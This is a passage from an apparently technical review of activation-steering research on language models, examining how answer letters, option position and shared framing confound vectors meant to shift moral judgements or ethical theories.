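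The index effect in this arrangement was 3.00 and the semantic effect was −0.33. Both are averages over the four models and three vectors, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length. They measure changes in the gap between two labels' log-probabilities. A change of 3.00 multiplies the odds in favour of the label with the target's index by about 20, while a change of −0.33 lowers the odds in favour of the target meaning by just over a quarter. The results for all six arrangements were as follows:

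| A means | B means | C means | Index effect | Semantic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Normal | Expected | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected | Taboo | Normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal | Expected | Taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal | Taboo | Expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo | Expected | Normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected | Normal | Taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The first row uses the original labels, so the two effects are identical by definition. A study that tested the vector only in this arrangement would have reported a large, apparently successful shift in judgement. The index effect was the larger of the two in all five other arrangements.

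The vectors probably encoded some meaning as well as letters. If a vector affected only the letters, adding 1.5 to the logit of C and subtracting 1.5 from that of A, then in the second arrangement the gap between C and A would rise by 3.00, and the gap between A ("expected") and B ("taboo") would fall by 1.50. The other two vectors would also give −1.50. The observed semantic effect was only −0.33, which suggests that the vectors also favoured the intended meaning, and that this weaker effect partly offset the effect of the letters. This estimate assumes that steering raises one letter's logit as much as it lowers the other's and leaves the third unchanged.

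### Letters or lines?

In the first test, A always appeared on the first line and C on the last, so letter and position were still confounded. To separate them, Gao and colleagues combined the six assignments of meanings with three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and all six orders of the lines. This gave 108 conditions for each vector and test pair. The main analysis left out combinations of meanings and labels that a model failed to match reliably when asked directly. The average effects, this time without subtracting those of random vectors, were:

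| Model | Semantic effect | Index effect | Row effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The index effect exceeded the row effect in every model. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the row effect was small, so what looked like a moral or social shift was mostly a shift between labels, not positional bias in the strict sense. Qwen, however, passed every label-matching check, so all 108 conditions count equally in its results, and a push towards certain labels alone would have left its row effect at zero. Its row effect was 1.22, which suggests that the steering had a substantial positional component alongside the effects of meaning and labels.

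Much of the index effect depended on the original letters. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits. The effect remained above zero for every model and set of labels, so some of it carried over to labels that were not used to build the vectors. Gao and colleagues caution that this does not show the models represent an abstract notion of "third option".

Without steering, the models' average accuracy with A, B and C was only 47% to 51%, compared with 33% for random guessing, so steering might have followed the letters only where a model couldn't do the task reliably. To check, Gao and colleagues looked at the test pairs that a model had answered correctly under all six assignments before steering. On these pairs, the index effect still exceeded the semantic effect, by 0.43 on average, so difficulty with the task can't be the whole explanation.

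### Where the letter effect arises

Gao and colleagues traced the effect to late layers and to the end of the prompt. For these tests they measured changes in probability, which are not comparable with the log-probability changes above. When they steered halfway through the layers, with vectors built there, the semantic effect exceeded the index effect by 6.1 percentage points. Three-quarters of the way through, the index effect was larger by 23.6 points. They gave the vectors the same length at every depth, so vector length can't explain the change. We would expect this pattern if the middle layers still carry the judgement in a form that later layers can match to any letter.

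The place in the prompt where Gao and colleagues recorded the activations mattered even more. Recording at the end of the scenario, before the model had read which letter stood for which judgement, reduced the index effect from 21.8 points to 0.4. But this didn't produce a better vector for social judgement, because the semantic effect also fell, from 1.7 points to 0.7, and the vector had little influence on the answers. The index effect also stayed near zero when they added the vector at the point where they had recorded the activations.

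They next found between 4 and 16 directions in each model that most strongly changed the logit gaps between A, B and C, and split each original vector into the part along these directions and the rest. In Llama, they needed only 4 directions out of 4,096. The part along these directions contained 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the index effect, while the rest kept 1.0%.

Some of this concentration is expected from the choice of directions, since a small change along any other direction should barely affect the letters' logits. But random vectors built from the same directions had an average index effect of only 0.9 points, compared with 20.7 for the part of the original vector along those directions, so the effect depended on how the original vector combined them. When Gao and colleagues removed this part and steered with only the remainder, the semantic effect fell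 from 1.8 points to 0.6, so the letter part had not been hiding a strong semantic effect.

This matters for one of the remedies Yuan and Vlachos list, which is to remove a vector's components along the directions that control the answer labels. On NormBank, a similar removal left a vector that had almost no effect on multiple-choice answers.

Gao and colleagues also built a vector of the same length as the original, using only the directions that raise one letter over another. Its index effect was 41.7 points, nearly twice that of the original vector. A vector with no information from the contrast between taboo and expected behaviour can therefore produce the same pattern more strongly.

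### When the effect follows meaning

Unlike the other models, Qwen had a larger semantic effect (2.20) than index effect (1.55) in the 108-condition test. The same difference appeared on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In all five reassignments of the labels, Qwen followed the meanings more than the original letters, while Gemma, Llama and Mistral did the opposite. Qwen was also the most accurate of the four on NormBank before steering. Steering may follow meaning more closely in models that handle reassigned labels better, but four models are too few to establish this.

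On Social Chemistry 101, a set of everyday actions labelled bad, ok or good, the average semantic effect across all four models was larger than the average index effect in every reassignment. The semantic effects ranged from 6.7 to 19.6 percentage points and the index effects from −2.3 to 10.2. These judgements are arguably closer to morality than many of NormBank's conventions, so the result counts against the claim that steering moral answers only changes which letter a model chooses.

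The Social Chemistry result doesn't show that moral content protects a vector from contamination, because several other things also changed. The training pairs contrasted different actions instead of one action in two contexts, and the dose was 1 instead of 0.8. Gao and colleagues also steered Llama, Mistral and Gemma about halfway through their layers, where steering had favoured meaning on NormBank too. Repeating the Social Chemistry test at the later layers would show whether the layer or the task made the difference.

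### Does balancing the letters solve the problem?

To see whether better construction would help, Gao and colleagues built a vector under each of the six assignments of meanings to A, B and C. They averaged the six and restored the result to the original vector's length. Each letter stood for each meaning equally often, so under the simple sum above the letter differences cancel exactly. They then repeated the 108-condition test. The table shows the index effect minus the semantic effect, so a negative number means that steering followed meaning more than index:

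| Model | Original vector | Balanced vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.66 | −2.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | −0.86 |
| Average | 0.58 | −0.96 |

Balancing helped in every model. In Llama and Gemma, it made the semantic effect larger than the letter effect, but Mistral still followed the index slightly more than the meaning. A negative number means that the semantic effect is larger, but the letter effect may still be present.

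In the kind of test researchers usually run, which keeps the original answer letters, the balanced vector had an effect of 1.26, compared with 4.62 for the original vector. A researcher who ran only this test would have chosen the original vector, even though it was contaminated. When the models had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected", the balanced vector had the larger effect, at 3.91 compared with 2.85.

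*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found a similar trade-off when models had to produce antonyms, a task without moral content. One type of vector worked best when the test had the same format as the examples used to build it, but it could mix the idea of an antonym with the examples' language or multiple-choice layout. Vectors from parts of the model that responded similarly across formats had smaller effects but carried over better to new formats.

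Gao and colleagues tested the balanced vector with the same assignments they had used to build it, and they averaged their results over those assignments. The results therefore don't show whether steering works equally well when the target is A, B or C. Tan and colleagues' balanced vectors did not work equally well across target letters.

Even a vector that follows meaning perfectly might push every case towards "expected", whatever the context. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested whether steering made the models better at ranking two contexts for the same behaviour, such as the engineer and the chef. The balanced vector lowered ranking accuracy by 0.25 to 0.73 percentage points relative to random vectors, depending on the answer format. Although its effect on the answers was cleaner, it did not make the models better at judging which behaviour suits which context.

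Balancing labels leaves other confounds in place. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built vectors from the difference between correct and wrong answers, and found that the vectors also reflected which answer the model already gave a higher probability. When they steered Gemma-3-4B-PT on BBQ and a set of safety questions, the same vector favoured whichever answer had been more probable before steering, whether correct or wrong. Letters are an unlikely explanation, because Yu and colleagues averaged each answer's score over different arrangements of the options.

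In a moral study, the corresponding confound would be the model's existing preference. If a researcher builds a vector for keeping promises from dilemmas in which the model already favours keeping them, the vector may strengthen whatever the model prefers. If the model leans towards treating the five new patients in the antidote case, the vector could then make it more willing to break the promise. To detect this, the researcher would need balanced letters, and both the training and test sets would need to include dilemmas in which the model favours keeping the promise and dilemmas in which it favours breaking it.

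## Can positional bias be located inside a model and reduced?

An answer's position can get into a steering vector by accident, but researchers can also build a vector for position on purpose. Adding this vector should move the model's choice from one position to another while the options stay the same, and removing it should make the choice depend less on order. Researchers have had partial success with both, though not on moral dilemmas. Removing it could also make the model less able to indicate which option it has chosen, because that requires some record of position.

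### Moving the correct answer from A to B

In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) studied how language models write multiple-choice questions, which is a different task from answering them and does not involve moral judgement. A good quiz spreads its correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D, but all ten models favoured some positions. Llama models often put the correct answer at A and Gemini models at B or C, and nearly every model used D too rarely.

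When the models wrote options without letters, nine of the ten put the correct answer first more often. DeepSeek-Reasoner's share rose from 28.5% to 55.2%. But when models answered questions, Zheng and colleagues found that removing the letters usually reduced the bias. A correction that works for one task may therefore fail on the other.

Tang and colleagues then looked for signs that a model chooses the correct answer's position before it writes any options. They trained a small classifier on activations from the question alone, and it predicted the position better than chance in every model they probed. To test whether these activations affect the position, they built two steering vectors for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One was the average activation for questions with the correct answer at B minus the average for those with the correct answer at A. The other came from the weights of a classifier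 trained to tell the two groups apart.

They steered the model on 200 questions that it had originally answered with A. The first vector worked best when applied at layer 13 to the second-to-last token of the question, where it changed 22.2% of the answers to B. Random vectors of equal length changed about 8% to 10%, so simply disturbing the model could account for nearly half of the effect. The classifier's vector changed 16% to 17% at best.

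These vectors come from comparing groups of different questions, so they may also reflect what the questions were about. The bias itself varies by subject. Under the standard prompt, Llama-3.2-3B's bias score was 0.19 for biology and 1.11 for history, out of a maximum of 1.5. If history made up 40% of the questions with the answer at B and 20% of those with the answer at A, the vector would include a fifth of the average difference between history questions and the rest.

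Steering did sometimes change the questions, as these examples from the study show:

| Before steering | After steering | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Study of organisms and their environment: ecology, at A | Same question: ecology, at B | The answer's position and one wrong option |
| World's largest desert: the Sahara, at A | Largest continent: Asia, at B | The question |
| World's largest island: Greenland, at A | Same question: the Southern Ocean, at B | All the options |
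| Heat released when a substance melts: heat of fusion, at A | Same question and options: latent heat, at B | Only the chosen letter |

All four count as a move from A to B, and Tang and colleagues don't report how common each kind was. The last example doesn't change where the model puts the correct answer, because heat of fusion stayed at A. The 22.2% therefore can't be read as the share of answers that moved while the content stayed fixed. Tang and colleagues also don't report whether steering made the model use the four positions more evenly. Instructing the models to balance the positions did make their use more even, especially in larger models and those that reason first.

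### Removing position from reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) controlled the content more closely in *One Bias After Another*, a study of reward models, which score responses so that developers can train a chatbot to produce higher-scoring ones. In one test, the prompt listed four possible answers in a sentence, without letter labels, and the reward model scored each as a response. An unbiased model would give the correct answer the highest score equally often whether it came first or last in the list.

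To find a direction for position, they recorded activations in the last layer while the model read the correct answer as the response. They averaged them over prompts that listed this answer first, subtracted the average over prompts that listed it last, and scaled the difference to a length of 1. Both averages covered the same questions and responses, so the subject matter cancelled. They then removed this direction, p, from every activation:

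h ← h − (p · h) p,

where p · h is the amount of h that lies along p. Suppose p is (1, 0) and the reward is the sum of the activation's two numbers. If a response has the activation (2, 3) when the prompt lists it first and (−1, 3) when the prompt lists it last, its reward is 5 or 2. After removal, both activations become (0, 3) and both rewards are 3.

The table shows the gap in accuracy between the two positions, in percentage points, before and after removal. GSM8K contains school maths problems, PlausibleQA contains factual questions, and BigBench contains a mix of tasks.

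| Test | DeBERTa | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | AllenAI-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37.2 → 8.7 | 4.4 → 2.4 | 7.5 → 2.5 | 24.3 → 19.1 | 18.2 → 16.2 |
| MMLU | 19.1 → 18.2 | 3.3 → 5.5 | 2.1 → 2.1 | 1.8 → 1.9 | 3.1 → 1.5 |
| PlausibleQA | 12.8 → 2.3 | 9.5 → 7.9 | 4.0 → 3.8 | 3.1 → 3.1 | 2.2 → 3.3 |
| BigBench | 24.1 → 21.3 | 21.1 → 19.9 | 9.5 → 9.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 7.4 → 7.2 |

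DeBERTa, the oldest model, favoured the last answer, while the others favoured the first. Removal nearly eliminated DeBERTa's bias on PlausibleQA and cut it by three-quarters on GSM8K, but hardly changed it on the other two tests. For the four newer models, the average gap fell only from 7.6 to 6.6 points, and the gap grew in three cells of the table.

A gap can shrink because the model has become less accurate. Fein and colleagues used the same method to remove a direction for response length. Before the removal, DeBERTa preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one 83.7% of the time when the correct one was long and 49.5% when it was short. Removing the direction almost closed this gap, but only by lowering the two figures to 46.6% and 45.8%, slightly worse than guessing. A study of position therefore needs to report the accuracy in each position as well as the difference.

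They also tested whether removing position lowered the models' accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 2.1 points, and the other models' by at most 0.7. DeBERTa's accuracy was already low, at 26.4%, compared with 69.8% to 89.4% for the others.

Accuracy on this test depends only on which response gets the highest reward, so it can miss other changes in the rewards. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, the average difference between the rewards for good and bad responses shrank from 10.68 to 6.94. Fein and colleagues think differences like this shrink because spurious influences on the reward have been removed. But RewardBench2 consists mostly of ordinary requests, where the position of an option in a list shouldn't matter, so the direction may also have carried information about response quality.

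Position can also affect a reward after its signal has been removed from the model's last layer. In a separate test on questions with lettered options, Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the answer's position from Skywork-Llama-8B's last layer. It scored 0.642, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After they removed the direction it had used, a new classifier scored only 0.516. Yet in the test without letters, this model kept most of its bias on GSM8K. The order of the list may affect how well earlier layers identify the correct answer. The last layer would then represent the effect as a poorer answer, which removing a direction for position could not undo.

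### Separating preference from position

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) wanted to steer a model's preferences without steering which position it chose. They showed Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and had it choose one to complete. They randomised the order within each pair and used Mazeika and colleagues' method to calculate each task's utility from the choices.

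They then trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from the model's activation at the end of a prompt containing only that task, and used the probe's weights as the steering vector. Since these prompts had no first or second option, the vector could not pick up a difference between positions from the activations.

The steering experiment added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. It ran every pair in both orders and steered towards the task in each position. Over 150 pairs, the model chose the steered task about 1% of the time at the largest negative dose and 99% at the largest positive dose. If steering always pushed the model towards the first position, the model would have chosen the steered task 50% of the time, because that task came first in half the trials. A random vector had no effect.

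A general push towards one position can't produce this result. But the vector might make a task more noticeable rather than more attractive, and Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out every explanation of this kind.

They also looked for the point at which the model stores its choice. They ran a pair of tasks in one order, copied the activation at the token that closes the user's message, and pasted it into a prompt with the reverse order. When they did this one layer at a time, the model's choice almost never changed up to layer 24. It changed more than half the time in layers 28 to 34, and almost never again at layer 35. They then pasted in the activations from all layers at once and varied the receiving prompt:

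| Receiving prompt | Choices that flipped |
|---|---|
| Same two tasks, in the reverse order | 84% |
| The same, with "Task 1" and "Task 2" as labels instead of "Task A" and "Task B" | 75% |
| Two unrelated tasks | 31% |

Gilg and colleagues attribute the 31% to a signal for position, because the original tasks were no longer there to choose, and the further 53 points to a signal for the preferred task. They call the evidence tentative, and this division has two problems. First, none of the conditions they describe changed the tasks and the labels together, so the 31% could partly reflect the label "Task A" or "Task B". Second, if the model prefers the same task in both orders, pasting in a preference for that task should not change its choice, so the flips for such pairs would have to come from position or the label.

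A signal for position inside a model is a positional bias only if it leans towards one position when each task appears equally often in each position. Finding such a signal does not by itself show bias, because a model that chooses the second task because of its content must still pass "second" to the layers that produce the answer.

Steering with a vector and removing it can also give very different results. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from the activations at every token, the model made the same choice on 98% to 99% of pairs, even though adding the vector could reverse almost any choice. The model evidently had other ways to reach its decision. Similarly, removing a vector that moves answers from A to B might leave a bias towards A intact. Results may not carry over to other models either. In a small test of ten pairs on Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted utilities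 very accurately, but steering with it had almost no effect.

### What would count as success on moral dilemmas?

None of these three studies used moral dilemmas. Huang cites a study that looks for such effects inside open-weight models as they respond to moral dilemmas, but it is anonymous and still under review. To be convincing, a study would have to reduce the effect of order without changing the model's stance or its performance on other tasks.

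The antidote case shows why a smaller order effect is not enough. Suppose the model's activation along one direction determines the logit gap between the first option and the second. The gap is 3 in favour of the first option when that option is breaking the promise, and 1 in favour of the first option when that option is keeping it. The average, 2, is the positional bias. The other 1 is the model's stance, which favours breaking the promise in both orders. Three interventions would make the order effect almost disappear:

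| Intervention | Logit gap for breaking the promise (listed first, listed second) | Probability of breaking it (listed first, listed second) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, −1 | 95%, 27% |
| Subtract the average bias of 2 | 1, 1 | 73%, 73% |
| Remove the whole direction | 0, 0 | 50%, 50% |
| Add 6 in favour of breaking the promise | 9, 5 | 99.99%, 99.3% |

Only the first intervention removes the bias and keeps the stance. Removing the whole direction also leaves the model unable to express a preference between the two options. Adding 6 leaves the bias at full strength but hides it by making the model nearly certain.

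The stance has to be measured in logits here, because removing the bias can change the average probability even when the stance stays the same. When the bias disappears, the probability of breaking the promise, averaged over the two orders, rises from 61% to 73%, but the average logit gap stays at 1. Numerical ratings would provide a second check. A prompt that asks about a single action has no order of options, so an intervention that affects only position should not change those ratings.

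The researcher should estimate the bias on one set of dilemmas and test the correction on others, including some where the model is almost evenly split between the options. The test should also include new labels, in case the correction captured a preference for the letters A and B rather than a position. As a control, the researcher should repeat the test with random directions of the same size.

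Exam questions can show whether the correction harms performance on other tasks. If the correction works, accuracy should rise when the answer options are in the least favourable order, and average accuracy should not fall. The model should also still be able to identify which of two options comes first.

Successfully correcting positional bias could make a model's results on the usual yes/no test look worse. Gemini 3 Flash is biased towards "no" and towards the first option, and these biases partly cancel when "yes" is listed first. If an open-weight model had the same biases, removing only the positional one would leave the bias towards "no" unopposed. The researcher would therefore need to test both orders and both question polarities again after the correction.

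## Does a vector named after a moral view control that view

A steering vector that does not encode answer letters or positions can still fail to do what its name suggests. In the antidote case, a "Kantian" vector should make a model reason from the duty to keep promises, but it might instead make the model moralise more in general or approve of any proposed action.

Neither of two 2026 studies gives good evidence that a vector controls the moral view it is named after. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) found a direction that separates questions about rules from questions about consequences, and adding it changed a model's verdicts. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) found that vectors for two rival ethical theories had almost the same effect on the reasons models gave. These results are compatible because the first study scored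 verdicts and the second scored reasons.

### Separating framing from judgement

Shi took everyday scenarios from three public collections and asked whether the actions in them were acceptable, framing the questions in two ways. Rule-framed questions include a norm, such as being careful around unfamiliar animals. In consequence-framed questions, Shi asked the model to consider the effects on the people involved. Within each framing, the collections' answers are "acceptable" for half the questions and "unacceptable" for the other half, which gives four groups of 180 training questions each.

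Balancing these groups, like balancing the letters A and B, keeps the difference between the verdicts out of a vector for framing. The prompts also contain no option letters, so a preference for a letter can't explain the results.

Shi trained one linear classifier to recognise the framing from the activations at the end of the prompt and another to recognise the correct judgement, and took each classifier's weights as a direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the framing direction correlated at 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with the judgement, while the judgement direction correlated at 0.86 with the judgement and 0.02 with the framing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave similar results. These models evidently don't represent both features on a single scale of strictness, with rules at one end and consequences at the other. The balanced design also favours this result, because framing and judgement are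 unrelated in the training data, so a framing classifier gains nothing from using the judgement.

For the steering tests, Shi added the framing direction to Qwen's activations at the last token of the prompt. The score was

log[P("acceptable") + P("yes")] − log[P("unacceptable") + P("no")],

with capitalised forms included. At a dose of 40, the direction moved this score up or down by 1.72 on average, while two random vectors moved it by 0.78 and 0.64. The direction therefore does more than disturb the model, although two random vectors give little idea of how much such vectors vary.

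The best evidence that the effect depends on the framing comes from Shi's steering at different layers. Among questions whose correct answer was "acceptable", the shift was 1.9 to 2.9 lower for rule-framed questions than for consequence-framed ones at every layer from 6 to 15. If steering pushed every question equally towards "acceptable", the difference would be zero. However, Shi doesn't report the same comparison for random vectors, which might also affect differently worded questions unequally.

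The sign of the effect is also unclear. For rule-framed questions with the correct answer "acceptable", Shi reports two different shifts at the same layer and dose, +2.03 and −1.08, and does not explain the difference. Shi describes a positive dose as a push towards consequence framing, but later attributes its effect to a link between rule framing and approval.

### A correction or a push towards "acceptable"?

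Shi also wrote ten pairs of questions in which the two framings have opposite correct answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a rare medicine that both a 70-year-old and a 10-year-old need, and the 70-year-old was first on the waiting list. Both questions ask whether giving the dose to the 70-year-old is acceptable. The expected answer is "acceptable" when the question cites the first-come-first-served rule, and "unacceptable" when it states that treating the child would save about 60 more years of life.

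Steering with a dose of 60 changed three of the ten answers to the rule-framed questions, raising accuracy from 40% to 70%. None of the answers to the consequence-framed questions changed, so accuracy there stayed at 80%. Shi argues that the direction must interact with the framing, because a general push towards "acceptable" would have changed answers in both groups.

But the scores for the consequence-framed answers did move towards "acceptable", by 2.61 on average, which multiplies the odds of that answer by about 14. Shi attributes the lack of changed answers to a ceiling effect, meaning that the model was too confident for the shift to matter. If the correct answers in every pair are the same as in the medicine example, a general push could produce the whole pattern in the same way, as these invented scores show.

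| Question | Correct answer | Score before | Score after adding 2.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-framed, narrowly wrong | Acceptable | −1.5 | +1.1 | Corrected |
| Rule-framed, clearly wrong | Acceptable | −4.0 | −1.4 | Still wrong |
| Consequence-framed, clearly right | Unacceptable | −5.0 | −2.4 | Still right |
| Consequence-framed, wrong | Unacceptable | +1.0 | +3.6 | Still wrong |

Every question gets the same steering, but accuracy improves only on the rule-framed ones. The numbers are also small, and a split of three changes to none would still occur about one time in five if steering were equally likely to change an answer in either group. Shi acknowledges that the conflict pairs are not definitive, and reports a 95% interval of 35% to 91% for the improved accuracy, which includes the original 40%.

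Other results also fit a general push toward approval. Shi reports that a positive dose raised the score in all four groups of the main test, and calls this a "rule-acceptance bias". Overall accuracy rose from 61.3% to 65.0%. The largest gain was on consequence-framed questions with the correct answer "acceptable", where the model had been right only 18.3% of the time. Because the model wrongly rejected so many of these actions, anything that made it more approving would improve its accuracy.

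Conflict pairs in which the rule forbids the action would help to show whether a vector strengthens the influence of rules or just pushes the model towards answering "acceptable". For example, a question might cite the duty to keep promises and ask whether the doctor with the antidote may break one. A stronger influence of rules should lower the score for "acceptable", while a general push towards that answer would raise it.

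The score also can't separate the answer word from the verdict, because it counts "yes" and "acceptable" together. A push towards the word "yes", a push towards the word "acceptable" and a preference for the affirmative verdict (Huang's verdict attachment) would all raise it. A researcher could separate these by asking instead whether the action is unacceptable and scoring each word on its own. Even if steering did make the model more approving, this wouldn't show that the model was reasoning from a rule.

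### Does the direction detect more than wording?

The two framings differ in wording as well as meaning, so a classifier can recognise them without detecting moral reasoning. Shi compared the activation classifier with three that used only the text. One checked for telltale words from a hand-picked list, and the other two learned from word counts. Shi tested them all on questions like those used for training and on 32 new ones with different phrasing.

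| Classifier | Familiar phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen keywords | 87.9% | 75.0% |
| Counts of single words | 100% | 50.0% |
| Counts of word pairs | 100% | 43.8% |
| Activations at layer 10 | 100% | 59.4% |

On the new questions, the activation classifier got 19 of 32 right, three more than guessing would get on average, and did worse than the keyword list. It beat the better of the two word-count methods by 9.4 points, or three questions. Shi reports this advantage as 15.6 points, but that is the gap to the worse method.

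Shi tested a classifier on each of four sources after leaving that source out of training. Accuracy was 90% or higher on three sources and 51.7% on the fourth, where questions in both framings begin with the same wording. The sources also contained different mixtures of the two framings, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise which source a scenario came from.

Shi concludes only that the direction measures "moral reasoning style sensitivity", meaning that the model distinguishes two ways of asking. This doesn't show that the model has adopted a moral theory. On neutral prompts, a model's position along the direction had no relationship with the style of reasoning it used (a correlation of −0.06). Removing the two directions had almost no selective effect on judgements, so the model doesn't depend on them.

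### Comparing a vector with its rival

Kantian deontologists ask whether an act follows a sound rule, while act utilitarians ask how much welfare it produces. Xu and Sun built vectors for both theories and argue that random vectors are too weak a control. A vector that strengthened all ethical reasoning would raise a Kantian score more than a random vector would, even if it had no specifically Kantian effect. They therefore use a competing-target test, which compares the Kantian vector with a utilitarian vector built in the same way.

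Let Y_K be the Kantian score of a response, from 0 to 1, and let v_K and v_U be the two vectors. The specificity of the Kantian vector is

Spec(K) = Y_K(with v_K) − Y_K(with v_U).

The utilitarian version swaps the roles, and the test uses the average of the two. These invented scores show how a vector can succeed against an unsteered model and fail against its rival:

| Condition | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
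|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kantian vector | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Each vector raises its own score by 0.10. But the rival vector achieves 0.06 of that, so the specificity is only 0.04.

Xu and Sun use an equivalence test to decide whether such a difference is too small to matter. This tests whether the data rule out an effect large enough to be useful. A nonsignificant result from an ordinary test for a difference from zero would not be enough, because that test can miss a real effect when the data are noisy. Xu and Sun set the margin for a useful effect at 1/12 (about 0.083), which is half a point on their six-point scoring scale. If the estimate is 0.04 and its upper 95% bound is 0.07, the specificity counts as below the margin, provided that a second statistical test agrees. If the bound is 0.12, the result is undetermined.

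They asked Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B for a decision and a free-text explanation, using an instruction that was neutral, named one of the theories, or named and defined it. They built each vector from the difference between activations under the instruction that defined the theory and activations under the neutral one, then added it at layer 20 of 32 while the model answered under the neutral instruction. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every response for both theories, with up to two points each for using the theory's standard, applying it to the situation and basing the conclusion on it.

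The instructions separated the theories almost completely, with specificities of 0.74 to 0.98. In the main steering experiment, every combination of construction method and positive dose fell below the margin in all three models, and the highest upper bound was 0.05. At the larger dose, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced word-for-word identical responses in 5% of cases for Llama, 8% for OLMo and 31% for Qwen. These matches are useful evidence because they don't depend on an evaluator's judgement. Xu and Sun repeated the test at this dose on 24 further situations and got the same result.

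However, the vectors looked alike partly because the main experiment used weak steering and neither vector had much effect. Even the larger dose was only a sixth to a half of the vectors' natural length, the average difference in activations that the defined instruction produces. In 14 of the 15 cases that Xu and Sun checked, the total change in the two scores was less than 1/12.

Follow-up tests at higher doses are more informative. Xu and Sun also built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, to check that their method could separate two targets when separation was possible. The table gives the average specificity of each pair of instructions or vectors:

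| Method | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions defining each theory | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Theory vectors, natural length | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Theory vectors, twice natural length | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Instructions naming each tone | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Tone vectors, natural length | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Tone vectors, twice natural length | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

At twice their natural length, the tone vectors exceeded the margin in every model. The theory vectors exceeded it only in OLMo, where the text also became less coherent or less accurate than the study's limits allowed. Both OLMo vectors lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian one lowered it further, so they differed more in strength than in direction. The other theory results at double length, and two of the three at natural length, were too imprecise to show that they fell below the margin.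 The word "interchangeable" in the title is therefore well supported for weak steering and less certain for strong steering, although every theory pair had a much smaller effect than the instructions.

The scoring has weaknesses too. In one example, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer chose school policy because it was fair and honest, without naming a theory, and the evaluator gave it 0.83 on both the Kantian and utilitarian scores. Such generous scores leave little room for a vector to raise them. A second evaluator, Claude Opus 4.6, gave lower Kantian scores, which correlated with the first evaluator's at only 0.22 to 0.34. However, it agreed with the first evaluator on the category of every result it checked in the main experiment. No human readers scored the responses.

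### Why the two vectors are so similar

An instruction to apply Kantian ethics, unlike a neutral instruction, calls for an ethical theory and specifies which one. Subtracting the neutral activations leaves both differences in the vector, and the utilitarian vector also contains the part that comes from being asked for a theory at all. Averaging over more situations doesn't remove this shared part, just as it doesn't remove the effect of a fixed answer letter.

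Xu and Sun write the vectors as

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d,

where s = (v_K + v_U)/2 is the part they share and d = (v_K − v_U)/2 is the part that distinguishes them. If v_K is (4, 1) and v_U is (4, −1), then s is (4, 0) and d is (0, 1). Suppose each unit of the first number raises both scores by 0.02, while each unit of the second raises the Kantian score by 0.02 and lowers the utilitarian score by the same amount. Adding v_K then raises the scores by 0.10 and 0.06, and adding v_U raises them by 0.06 and 0.10, which gives the invented results above.

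For two vectors of equal length with a cosine of c, the share of each vector's squared length that lies along their difference, d, is (1 − c)/2. The real Kantian and utilitarian vectors had cosines of 0.85 to 0.90, so d accounted for only 5% to 8%. The tone vectors had cosines of 0.2 to 0.5, so d accounted for 25% to 40%. This fits the finding that the tone vectors worked better against each other.

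To find out what the shared part, s, represents, Xu and Sun recorded activations under several other instructions. The shared part was closer in direction to a request to apply an unnamed ethical theory than to an added paragraph with no moral content. Instructions to apply three other theories, including virtue ethics, also produced it, as did instructions to take an economic or legal perspective. The part common to the economic and legal instructions had a cosine of about 0.7 with s. The shared part may therefore represent a request to apply any framework, ethical or not.

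Adding s alone isn't neutral between the two theories, though. It moved responses towards Kantian reasoning between a seventh and a third as much as the instructions did. A random vector of the same length also moved them that way, about a tenth as much as the instructions, because it lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. The effect of s was clearly larger than the random vector's only in OLMo. A researcher who tested only a Kantian vector could easily mistake this shift for successful steering.

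### How much can the separating direction do?

Steering along d alone avoids the shared request. At its natural length, this direction recovered about a tenth of the instructions' effect, no more than a random vector as long as the original theory vectors. Higher doses recovered between a quarter and four tenths of the effect before the responses lost too much coherence or accuracy, compared with at most an eighth for a random vector of similar length. The direction therefore carries some information about which theory to apply, but steering along it is much less effective than instructing the model.

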